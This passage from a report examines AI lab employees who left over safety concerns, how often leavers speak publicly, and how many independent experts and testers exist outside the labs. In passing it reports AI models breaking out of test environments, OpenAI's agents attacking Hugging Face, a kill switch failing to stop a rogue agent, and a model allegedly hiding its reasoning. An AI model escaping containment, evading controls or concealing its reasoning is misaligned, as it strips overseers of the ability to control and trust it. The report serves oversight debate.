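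Coxon attributed the spread of his warning mainly to timing, since AI models had recently broken out of their test environments at several companies. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation for why Hinton's warning had not spread as widely. Hinton spoke five months after ChatGPT appeared, when most people were astonished by AI and politicians still regarded extinction as a fringe subject. Coxon also prepared by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out. And he was leaving the lab with the strongest reputation for caution, which few people had publicly left over safety.

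Anthropic did not immediately comment. The responses people remember came from two employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who confirmed parts of Coxon's warning. Hubinger called him "correct" but also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon and Hubinger as believing in the same danger but disagreeing about whether to keep working under it. That is fair, but their claims covered different periods. Coxon wrote that AI builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for the next ten years. Hubinger may think the chance before 2030 is much smaller, and Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

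### David Robinson

In October 2026 David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, published an essay in The Atlantic about why he had left after more than three years. Tom's Hardware summarised his case in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson argued that OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, and that this practically guarantees failures. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted the labs to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers add layers of protection so that no single fault or mistake causes a disaster.

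Robinson also wrote that he thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible, so he decided to try from outside. Karnofsky and Carlsmith expected to do more good inside a lab, and Robinson concluded the opposite after three years of trying. His experience is more informative than their predictions, but it comes from one person at one company in a year of unusual crises.

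### New facts and judgements

These people mostly published judgements. The table separates general criticism from specific criticism and picks out what outsiders could not have known before.

| Former employee | Kind of criticism | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton (Google) | General | Hardly any |
| Leike (OpenAI) | Mostly general | His team sometimes ran short of computing power |
| Saunders (OpenAI) | General, later specific | Engineers could have stolen the best models |
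| Brundage (OpenAI) | General | Company review made it hard to publish |
| Balaji (OpenAI) | Specific | Hardly any, since his essay used public sources |
| Adler (OpenAI) | General, later specific | What his team found in 2021 |
| The court brief (OpenAI) | Specific | What Altman told staff about the non-profit |
| Sharma (Anthropic) | General | None |
| Hitzig (OpenAI) | Specific, about a public plan | Hardly any |
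| Coxon (both) | General | How colleagues talk about the danger in private |
| Robinson (OpenAI) | Mostly general | Little beyond his own experience, in press summaries |

Saunders's claim about stolen models and the signers' account of Altman's speech are among the most specific disclosures in the table. Saunders made his claim to a Senate subcommittee and the signers gave their account to a court, where people usually have more legal protection than on social media. That may be a coincidence, but former employees who worry about breaching confidentiality have good reason to save the details for those settings.

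Coxon's main claim, that people who build AI fear it, was already well documented. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what industry leaders believe. He added the claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which no survey had shown. Hubinger and Marks only partly supported this claim, because neither described a particular executive's private fears.

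Surprisingly few of these former employees blamed confidentiality for being vague. Hinton had been considering Google's interests, and Brundage blamed the company's review of publications. Saunders's "no comment" is consistent with a promise of silence but does not prove there was one. The signers of the Right to Warn letter did blame their confidentiality agreements. For most of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether a general statement hides something specific. Sharma, who left to write poetry, may have known of a decision that would have alarmed the public, or he may have had no particular decision in mind.

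### What the statements changed

OpenAI withdrew its exit papers in May 2024 after former employees complained. This was the clearest policy change to follow such a complaint, and it resulted more from the contracts that Kelsey Piper published than from anyone's opinion. None of the resignation statements had such a direct effect.

Leike's complaint about computing power came closest to changing OpenAI's conduct, because it gave senators a specific question that the company had to answer. OpenAI had made a numerical promise, and Leike, who was in a position to know, suggested that it wasn't keeping it. Altman replied to the senators with a new promise but didn't say how much computing power the team had received, so the complaint didn't produce evidence that OpenAI's conduct had changed.

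In 2025, OpenAI decided to keep its non-profit in control, less than a month after twelve former employees asked for this in a court brief. The brief is unlikely to have decided the matter, because Musk was suing, two attorneys general were examining the restructuring plan, and many other people had objected. It may have helped by showing the attorneys general that staff had relied on the old structure.

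Coxon had the largest audience, and his influence is the hardest to trace. Senator Sanders promised his bill the day after Coxon's post, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Sanders had recently proposed barring superintelligent models in response to concerns that lab staff had raised in July. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already written that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, and by the end of the month six companies had promised the White House that they would police themselves. Coxon probably made the subject harder for politicians and executives to ignore that week, and he got an invitation to testify to the New York City Council. But the movement towards a slowdown had begun without him, and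 the companies' promises fell well short of the temporary ban he had suggested.

Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture resembled the criticism in the lawsuit California filed a few weeks later, but there is no public evidence that his essay prompted the suit, which followed a separate investigation.

### Reasons to discount a leaver's word

An employee who loses an argument may leave angry and describe the whole company in terms of that argument. Leike wanted more computing power for his own team, as almost every research manager does, and a company could refuse him without neglecting safety. His complaint is stronger than the usual one because OpenAI had publicly promised the resources. Readers can judge Hitzig's case against advertising for themselves, whatever her feelings about OpenAI.

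Former employees also know their own part of the company best. Anthropic was right to correct the impression that Sharma ran safety there. Coxon worked on pretraining, not alignment, and had been at Anthropic for only four months when he described what its staff believed. His former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher". This makes him a weaker witness to how well Anthropic's safety methods work, but it matters less for his account of how researchers talk to one another, which a normal researcher is well placed to hear.

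Several of the critics went on to jobs that gave them a stake in being proved right. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, within days of his posts. Todor Markov was already working there when he supported the court brief with a declaration. Brundage runs an organisation whose services labs would need if his advice on audits were adopted. Gizmodo noted that Coxon was considering independent commentary or work for an auditing body, and that he would now have more choices than a week earlier. These moves don't show whether the critics were sincere or opportunistic, since people who distrust one lab naturally move to one they trust more, or to a group that monitors them all.

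The pressures on former employees can also make them too kind to the company. They may still own shares, need references, have friends there or want a contract later. Hinton praised Google on the day he began publicly warning about AI, and Brundage left OpenAI on good terms. Readers who discount every harsh statement because of the speaker's motives should be wary of friendly ones too.

A former employee's motives matter most when nobody can check their claims. Readers of Sharma's letter have little besides his character and former position to judge it by, but OpenAI could have settled Leike's complaint about computing power by publishing how much his team asked for and how much it got.

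## How many leavers speak

All the former employees in the previous section spoke publicly, so their cases cannot show how common that is. Calculating a rate would also require counting the people who left a frontier lab and said nothing, and nobody appears to have done so systematically. As of March 2026, no academic analysis of the departures existed, according to *The People Who Built These Systems Are Leaving Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an online database on AI governance. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a paper from May, traces where OpenAI's senior safety researchers went, often to Anthropic or to new companies.

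Two partial counts from 2024 concern OpenAI. One is the number of people who had confirmed they were free to criticise the company, and the other is an estimate of how many of its safety staff had left.

### The canaries list

A week after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it, aysja (2024), in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, asked those former staff to say publicly whether they were free to criticise the company. The idea was based on the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, so customers can infer what happened. Former employees who were still bound could not say so, but each person who confirmed being free would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound.

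aysja and some collaborators compiled an incomplete list of former staff and concluded that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released, or about 1 per cent. By the post's count, seven people in all had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign.

The 1 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many leavers were free to speak. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the half a dozen or so former employees she had been in touch with before the release all later told her OpenAI had released them, and that many others had since confirmed the same. She said the great majority of people who got the company's email made no immediate public comment.

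Some had a legal reason not to announce their release. One man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on admitting that the agreement existed, so announcing his release would have broken the contract. He asked human resources for permission and got it. Jacob Hilton, another former employee whom OpenAI had released, thought most people kept quiet either because they did not want to be associated with a controversy or because they had no wish to disparage OpenAI and so did not think their release mattered much.

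aysja worried most about former OpenAI staff who now worked on AI policy or on testing AI systems, and originally named nine of them. Four came off the list. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot reported that they had never signed, and Beth Barnes, who headed research at METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her. So four of the nine people named individually answered, compared with about one in a hundred of the former staff as a whole. Being asked by name, in a job where independence matters, seems to have made a large difference.

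Little changed afterwards. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, Garrett Baker opened a market asking whether he would see good evidence by the end of 2024 that each of the nine was free to criticise OpenAI. By September 2024 he had settled the question for Irving, Barnes and Painter, and traders put the chance for each of the other six at 59 to 70 per cent. In January 2025, after the deadline, those six stood at 6 or 7 per cent. The chances fell because the year had ended without the evidence Baker asked for, not because traders had decided that the six were gagged. One of the six, Zwetsloot, had already told aysja that he never signed, so even people who followed the subject closely missed some confirmations.

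Barnes's comment helps explain why people who are free to speak may not. She had signed the release but assumed it could not forbid reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not recall fear of a financial penalty affecting her decisions. In her experience, the biggest obstacles were confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power (a lab can lose interest in working with a critic, or make life harder for her former colleagues), and many researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. OpenAI removed none of these obstacles when it released former employees from non-disparagement terms in May 2024.

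### The loss of OpenAI's safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, a loss of about 47 per cent, mostly within a few months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He counted only people who worked on the long-term dangers of very capable systems, and noted that others at the company worked on the safety of its current models. By October, Fortune (2024) was describing the loss as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", which is a broader group.

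He had left in April, so he was relying partly on what friends told him, and he was already one of OpenAI's best-known critics. But in its reply to Goldman, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and did not offer a different number. A bigger weakness of the estimate is that it lacks a comparison. Turnover is high at fast-growing technology companies, so it is hard to tell how unusual 47 per cent was without knowing what share of, say, OpenAI's product engineers left in the same months.

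The estimate also does not show how many of the 14 objected to what OpenAI was doing. Kokotajlo suspected that their reasons resembled his own and described the departures as people "individually giving up", but he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. Most of what the public heard about the quiet leavers' motives therefore came from him.

### A count of ten people

Goldman's article named ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left OpenAI. They make a usable group because she chose them for having worked on safety and left, not for having spoken publicly. The table below sorts them by what each is known to have said about OpenAI after leaving. "None found" means that press coverage of the departures records no criticism by that person, who may still have criticized OpenAI in a podcast or a forum.

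| Former employee | Public criticism of OpenAI after leaving | Known move to another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | General, with one specific complaint about computing power | Anthropic |
| Todor Markov | Specific, in a declaration to a court | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | Specific, as a signer of the same court brief | Not established |
| John Schulman | None found | Anthropic, then Mira Murati's start-up |
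| Ilya Sutskever | None found | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | None found | Not established |
| Collin Burns | None found | Not established |
| Jonathan Uesato | None found | Not established |
| Steven Bills | None found | Not established |
| Yuri Burda | None found | Not established |

Three of the ten criticised OpenAI, but two cases are doubtful. Wu signed a joint brief about the company's legal structure, and a count of safety warnings alone might exclude him, leaving two. Sutskever helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which is about the strongest criticism a board member can make, but he did so while still at the company. Including him gives four. The share is therefore between 20 and 40 per cent. Two of the ten made specific criticisms, or three if Leike's complaint about computing power is included.

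At least four of the ten went to other labs: Schulman, Leike, Markov and Sutskever, who started his own. The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI's safety researchers have tended to move to Anthropic. Schulman left in August 2024 to do hands-on alignment work at Anthropic, and his farewell was friendly (Fortune, 2024). Within six months he had joined the start-up of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (Fortune, 2025). Leike and Markov were two of the three people who criticised OpenAI, and they did not become independent experts by leaving.

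Even if the ten were a random sample of departing safety staff, three critics among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Adding five more safety researchers who left OpenAI in the first half of 2024 brings the group to fifteen. Of these five, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised the company, while no criticism by Pavel Izmailov or Ryan Lowe is on record. Six of the fifteen, or 40 per cent, were therefore critics, with a range of 33 to 47 per cent depending on how the same two doubtful cases are classified. The rate may be higher in the larger group partly because people who speak out are more likely to appear on lists of leavers. Fifteen is also more than the fourteen departures Kokotajlo estimated, so either his figure was a little low or he did not count some of these people as AGI safety staff.

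The rate for OpenAI's former staff as a whole is much lower. At least sixteen had publicly criticised the company by April 2025, namely the twelve signers of the court brief, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Miles Brundage and Suchir Balaji. That is equal to about 3 per cent of the number on aysja's list of more than 500. The comparison is loose, because some of the sixteen left after she made the list and the count must miss some less famous critics. But even twice as many critics would be only about 6 per cent. A departing safety researcher was probably several times more likely to criticise OpenAI than a typical leaver.

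### When they spoke

Much of the criticism that reached a wide public came within a few days of the critic's departure, as with Leike, Brundage, Zoë Hitzig and Jacob Coxon. A resignation is news for a short time, so someone who has decided to explain it has good reason to do so then. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "loud quitting" in one week of February 2026.

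Other leavers waited before going public. Steven Adler left OpenAI at the end of 2024 and went public in January, Fortune (2025) reported. Balaji waited about two months and Saunders about five, and Markov's declaration came at least seven months after he left. Because of these delays, any count depends on when it is made. If someone had sorted Goldman's ten names on the day her article appeared, Leike might have been the only critic among them, a rate of 10 per cent.

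Criticism of OpenAI increased after it released its former staff on 23 May 2024. Twelve days later, seven former employees signed the Right to Warn letter. Saunders began to speak openly that summer, and the court brief followed in April 2025. It is hard to say how much of this the release caused. Leike had posted his criticism six days before the release, and Kokotajlo had never signed the exit papers, so neither needed the release to speak out. The scandal over the papers had also made reporters eager to hear from former staff. Markov and Wu went to court eleven months after the release because Elon Musk's lawsuit gave them an opportunity.

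If only the promise not to criticise had held back damaging facts, many should have come out after the release. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published by *Platformer* when the June letter appeared, found that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's newspaper interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signers may have had few such facts to report, but their confidentiality duty, which the release left in place, could also explain why so few came out.

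### Why the loud and the silent are hard to compare

Press lists of departing researchers can't show what share of leavers speak out, because journalists choose people who have already spoken. In September 2026 a Greek HuffPost article, *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, profiled Coxon and nine other scientists who had resigned and issued warnings. The following month New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese summary by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, some left because they feared losing control of the technology, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought research on unemployment would be better done outside the companies. Articles like these show the variety of critics well, but they leave out people such as Schulman, who left on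 good terms.

Such lists can also make a silent leaver look like a critic. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* included Sutskever among researchers who had left with warnings, and stated that he had resigned over core disagreements about safety research. That may well be why he resigned, but his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Piper understood that his non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI was mutual, which would have excluded him from the release. His public silence could therefore reflect contentment, caution or a contractual obligation.

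The founders of Anthropic present the same difficulty on a larger scale. They left OpenAI partly over safety but have said little in public about what exactly went wrong. Piper thought it likely that they too had mutual agreements. If she is right, any tally would count one of the most important groups of safety-minded leavers as mostly silent, for reasons that have little to do with whether they had criticisms.

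Most of the 500 people on aysja's list, however, may have stayed silent simply because they had nothing to warn anyone about. Goldman pointed out that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun regard the fear of AI destroying humanity as overblown, and a former employee who agrees with them has no reason to sound an alarm. Labs hire safety researchers to look for dangers, so these researchers are more likely than other employees to find some, and reporters are more likely to call them when they leave.

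A new job can also keep a well-informed critic quiet. Hilton argued that people who move into AI policy or evaluation have another reason not to attack particular companies, because they do not want to seem partisan. aysja was not surprised that ordinary former staff stayed silent, but she found it odd in these people because she thought nobody still bound by such an agreement should hold such a post. A government tester who refuses to comment on OpenAI may be behaving properly, but outsiders need to know that she is free to comment.

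Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names. One or both could be among the seven people in the table with no criticism on record, which would raise the rate to four or five in ten.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Fortune (2026) reports that most public criticism by leavers has been aimed at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided it before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had sixteen such critics by April 2025, while Anthropic had at least three by the autumn of 2026: Mrinank Sharma, Coxon, and Benton, who left for METR. Google had Geoffrey Hinton, who praised the company as he left, and one former DeepMind employee signed the Right to Warn letter.

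We can't calculate rates from these numbers, because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published how many people have left. Anthropic's three critics would be 3 per cent of its leavers if 100 people had left, about the same as the rough figure for OpenAI, and 1 per cent if 300 had left. Fewer people have probably left Anthropic than OpenAI, since Anthropic is younger and has tended to attract staff from its rivals. Fortune (2025) mentioned Leike and two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, among those who had moved to Anthropic.

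Leavers also become free to speak at different times. A researcher under one of DeepMind's paid non-competes may still be drawing a Google salary months after leaving, so counting only those who speak within the first few months could make DeepMind's leavers look more contented than they are.

A fair comparison could start with the author lists of the technical reports that the three labs published in the same year, which name hundreds of people whether or not they later complained. Researchers could then check who had left, follow each leaver for two years, and sort their public statements by the same rules. Most of this information is already public on professional profiles and personal websites. Sorting the statements would still require judgement, as it does for Wu and Sutskever, but the total would include leavers who stayed silent.

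## How many qualified experts remain outside the labs

When experts go silent after joining a lab, or leave one quietly, the public loses less if many others can judge the lab's models. These outside experts work mainly at universities, non-profit research groups and government institutes. No register lists them, so the closest thing to a count comes from surveys of where people with doctorates in AI go to work.

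### New doctorates

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives figures on the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. The figures come from a questionnaire that the Computing Research Association (CRA) sends to university departments.

| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
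| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

Industry's share of graduates fell from 77 per cent to 65 per cent in two years. The number entering industry stayed flat, though Stanford HAI's summary of the chapter describes the share as flat. Of the 80 extra graduates, 66 went into academia, and Stanford HAI concluded that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

In *Science* in 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from about 21 per cent in 2004. The 2024 share is only back to its 2017 level. Many of the 145 who stayed in academia probably took temporary research posts, and some will move to companies when those posts end.

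Newer figures for computing as a whole show little change. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* puts industry's share of new PhDs at 60.4 per cent in 2020 and 61.4 per cent in 2025. But the departments CRA tracks awarded 50.6 per cent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020, so the number of graduates who chose something other than industry probably grew too. That growth may not last, because 15.6 per cent fewer students started these doctorates in 2025 than in the peak year of 2021.

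The size of the pool depends heavily on who counts as an AI expert. Stanford HAI also counts degrees in a broader group of AI software subjects, including computer programming and applied mathematics. By that count, the United States alone produced about 6,000 new PhDs in 2024, more than ten times the number in the table. Most of these graduates probably could not assess a frontier model without further training. A doctorate is also a crude test of competence, because some leading lab researchers never earned one.

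### Professors

Universities were losing established researchers to companies before frontier labs existed. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* identified 211 AI professors who took full-time or part-time posts in industry between 2004 and 2018. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68 per cent of them worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Over roughly the same period, the earnings needed to be in the top 1 per cent rose, after inflation, from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

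Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed far more patents. They estimated the total loss at about 1,000 public AI papers a year. Having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, widely cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. The researchers who leave are therefore disproportionately those whose public work has recently attracted attention.

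The latest survey of professors is more reassuring. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* gives reasons for 267 departures from computing departments in 2025: 105 people retired, 101 moved to another university, and only 20 (7.5 per cent) took a job outside academia. Departments also reported hiring 55 people from industry, but most went into teaching or other posts off the tenure track. The survey covers all of computing, so it would not reveal whether many of the few dozen professors who know most about frontier models had left.

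A professor can also take a company's money without leaving the university. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. A count of professors therefore overstates the number of independent experts by a growing amount.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even a professor with no ties to a lab usually has to judge its models from the outside. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and academia produced one. The research group Epoch AI chose these 95 by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations, so the exact share depends on its judgement, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. In 2010, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, industry built only 11 per cent of the largest models.

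Money explains much of the change. The US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the areas that need the most computing power, especially work on the large general models that labs build, and warned that one result is less scrutiny of influential models.

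What an outsider most needs to know falls roughly into three groups.

- **Training data.** A lab can report that its model scored 90 per cent on an exam. Someone who doesn't know whether the questions were in the training data can't tell how much of that score came from memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing how much data they use for several of their largest models, as well as the models' size and how long training took.
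- **Unreleased models.** Labs test models, and often use them internally, before anyone else can. An outsider usually gets only the finished product, with its safeguards on. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the design of Astra, for example, to check the disputed report that it hid more of its reasoning.
- **Internal incidents.** Hugging Face could report the attack by OpenAI's agents because it was the victim. If a model evades its controls but does no damage outside the lab, there may be no one else to report it.

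Outsiders can work out some of this. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train a model from the company's hardware, or by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose figures are known. Outsiders can also question a released model as often as they can afford. But the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private, and only four models had open-source training code, which makes it hard to check safety claims that depend on how a model was trained. Developers are also disclosing less. A Fudan University commentary on the AI Index reports that their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates disclosure, fell from 58 to 40.

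### Whether people or access is scarcer

One view is that the bottleneck is access to models, not the number of experts. If a lab refuses to let anyone study a model before release, doubling the number of AI professors would not produce a single independent judgement of it, but the public would learn something as soon as the lab admitted one competent team. Testing a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so outsiders don't need a lab's budget to be useful.

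The shortage of people becomes visible when a lab does give outsiders access. METR, for example, had to bring in Ryan Greenblatt to help it read OpenAI's records of that attack. Someone who has never trained a very large model may not know which record to ask for or which explanation to doubt, and most people with that experience work at the labs. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* noted a similar problem in university research groups, which may lack engineers who specialise in the necessary hardware.

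Universities' failed searches suggest that qualified people exist but prefer other offers. In 45 of the 98 responses that CRA received about unfilled posts in 2025, candidates had turned the job down, and in 21 no suitable person had been found. Some of those candidates probably chose another university, but public bodies and charities cannot match what the richest companies pay. Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

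Limited access currently seems to constrain outside scrutiny more than a shortage of experts does, because several outside groups could examine more than the labs let them see. If every lab opened its unreleased models and incident records to outsiders next year, the shortage of experienced people would probably become the main constraint within months.

### A few large donors

Many of the non-profit experts depend on the same few donors. A grant from a charity does not disqualify anyone as an independent expert, but the donor may have a stake in a lab, and a researcher who needs the grant renewed has some reason to care what the donor thinks.

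Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest donor to AI safety work outside the labs. It employed Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky before they joined Anthropic. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. People in the field have estimated that it provides about half or more of philanthropic spending on AI safety. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Redwood Research, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours have received its grants.

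Open Philanthropy's ties to the labs go back to 2017, when it promised OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, early DeepMind investor and another major donor to AI safety, led that round.

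Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so he would not profit personally if their price rose. But if the proceeds pay for grants, the recipients still gain from Anthropic's success. Anthropic's staff may also become donors. Carlsmith, for one, accepted equity partly because he could give much of it away. Some critics of the labs could then depend on donations that are worth more when a lab does well.

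Groups accused of depending on the labs have responded in different ways. METR does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Epoch AI apologised after disclosing in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

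That case concerned a lab's money, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a donor's. The main danger with a dominant donor is probably that the field becomes too uniform, even if the donor never asks anyone to go easy on a lab. A donor who worries about human extinction will tend to fund people who share that worry, so researchers who think it exaggerated, or who care more about discrimination or jobs, will be less well represented among the outside experts.

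The statistics on doctorates and models also have ties of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (Business Data Solutions, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the AI Index's supporters. That is a reason to check the index's interpretations against its numbers, as with the share of PhDs going to industry, but the underlying data come from other organisations.

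### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. It recruited some of them from the labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and has been much smaller, with dozens of staff in its early years. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million for 2024.

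These testers can see things that most professors cannot. In 2024 the two institutes tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. But the labs gave this access voluntarily, and a lab that disliked a report could have made the next test harder to arrange. That gave the institutes a reason to be tactful even though the labs did not pay them. The British institute also accepts help from labs for some of its work. For example, Anthropic was one of the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute announced in July 2025.

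Government employees also face restrictions unrelated to the labs. British civil servants need permission to disclose official information, and they speak on behalf of ministers when they give evidence to a parliamentary committee. An expert at the institute who thinks the government is too lenient with a lab can't simply tell a committee so. The institute has also said it will not declare any system "safe".

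US agencies usually have to clear their congressional testimony with the White House budget office. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. But she has some advantages over a lab employee. The First Amendment gives her limited protection when she speaks as a private citizen on matters of public concern, and federal whistleblower law can protect disclosures to the press, as it did in Robert MacLean's case.

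### Eight invented experts

The table shows how quickly the pool of independent experts can shrink. It applies the definition of an independent expert (no current pay, equity or silence agreement from a frontier lab) to eight invented people, all able to assess a frontier model. Each row adds a rule to those above it.

| Rule added | Who drops out | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| No current pay from a lab | A professor who works for a lab one day a week | 7 |
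| No equity in a lab | An engineer who left a lab last year and cannot yet sell her shares | 6 |
| No promise to avoid criticism | A former manager who sold his shares but signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement | 5 |
| No confidentiality duty to a lab | A former safety researcher without shares, a non-profit evaluator who tests unreleased models, and a government tester | 2 |
| No grant from a donor with a stake in a lab | A non-profit researcher who studies released models | 1 |

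The person left at the end is a professor who lives on a university salary and does her research with public grants.

The number of independent experts is five, or two if a confidentiality duty counts as a silence agreement. The stricter count excludes the only three with inside knowledge of a lab. The other two can speak freely, but they know only what the labs have released.

It makes more sense to ask what each confidentiality duty covers. If the evaluator may publish her conclusions after the lab has checked the text for trade secrets, she can still tell the public that the model failed a test, and her audience loses little. If the lab can block the whole report, she is closer to a contractor than to an independent expert. The former safety researcher can speak freely about other companies but may have to be vague about the one she knows best. The limits on what the government tester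 may say come mostly from his employer.

The example includes one of each type, but the real proportions are unknown. Some of these figures would be easy to collect. Universities generally require professors to declare outside work, so a computing department could publish how many of its AI faculty receive money from a frontier lab and how many hold shares in one, without naming anyone.

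## Who is heard by legislatures and the press

Independent experts can inform the public only if legislators and reporters call on them. The witness lists of four public US hearings on AI give some idea of who has been called.

| Hearing | Lab staff | Former lab insiders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | None | Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
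| US Senate, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | None | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| US Senate, September 2024 | None | Helen Toner and William Saunders (OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (Google), David Evan Harris (Meta) | None |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Morgan Dwyer (OpenAI), Logan Graham (Anthropic), Alice Friend (Google), Shane Cahill (Meta) | Jacob Coxon (OpenAI and Anthropic), Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI), Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) | City officials, advocacy groups and members of the public |

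In 2023, senators heard a lab's chief executive testify alongside academics who had never worked for a lab. By 2026, the best-known witnesses all worked for AI companies or had recently left them. Four hearings are too few to establish a trend, and their organisers chose witnesses to suit the subject.

### The Senate hearings

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, an independent witness challenged OpenAI's chief executive in a way that an employee could hardly have done. When the senators asked Altman about his worst fear, he talked mainly about jobs. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the labs, told them that Altman had not really answered. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

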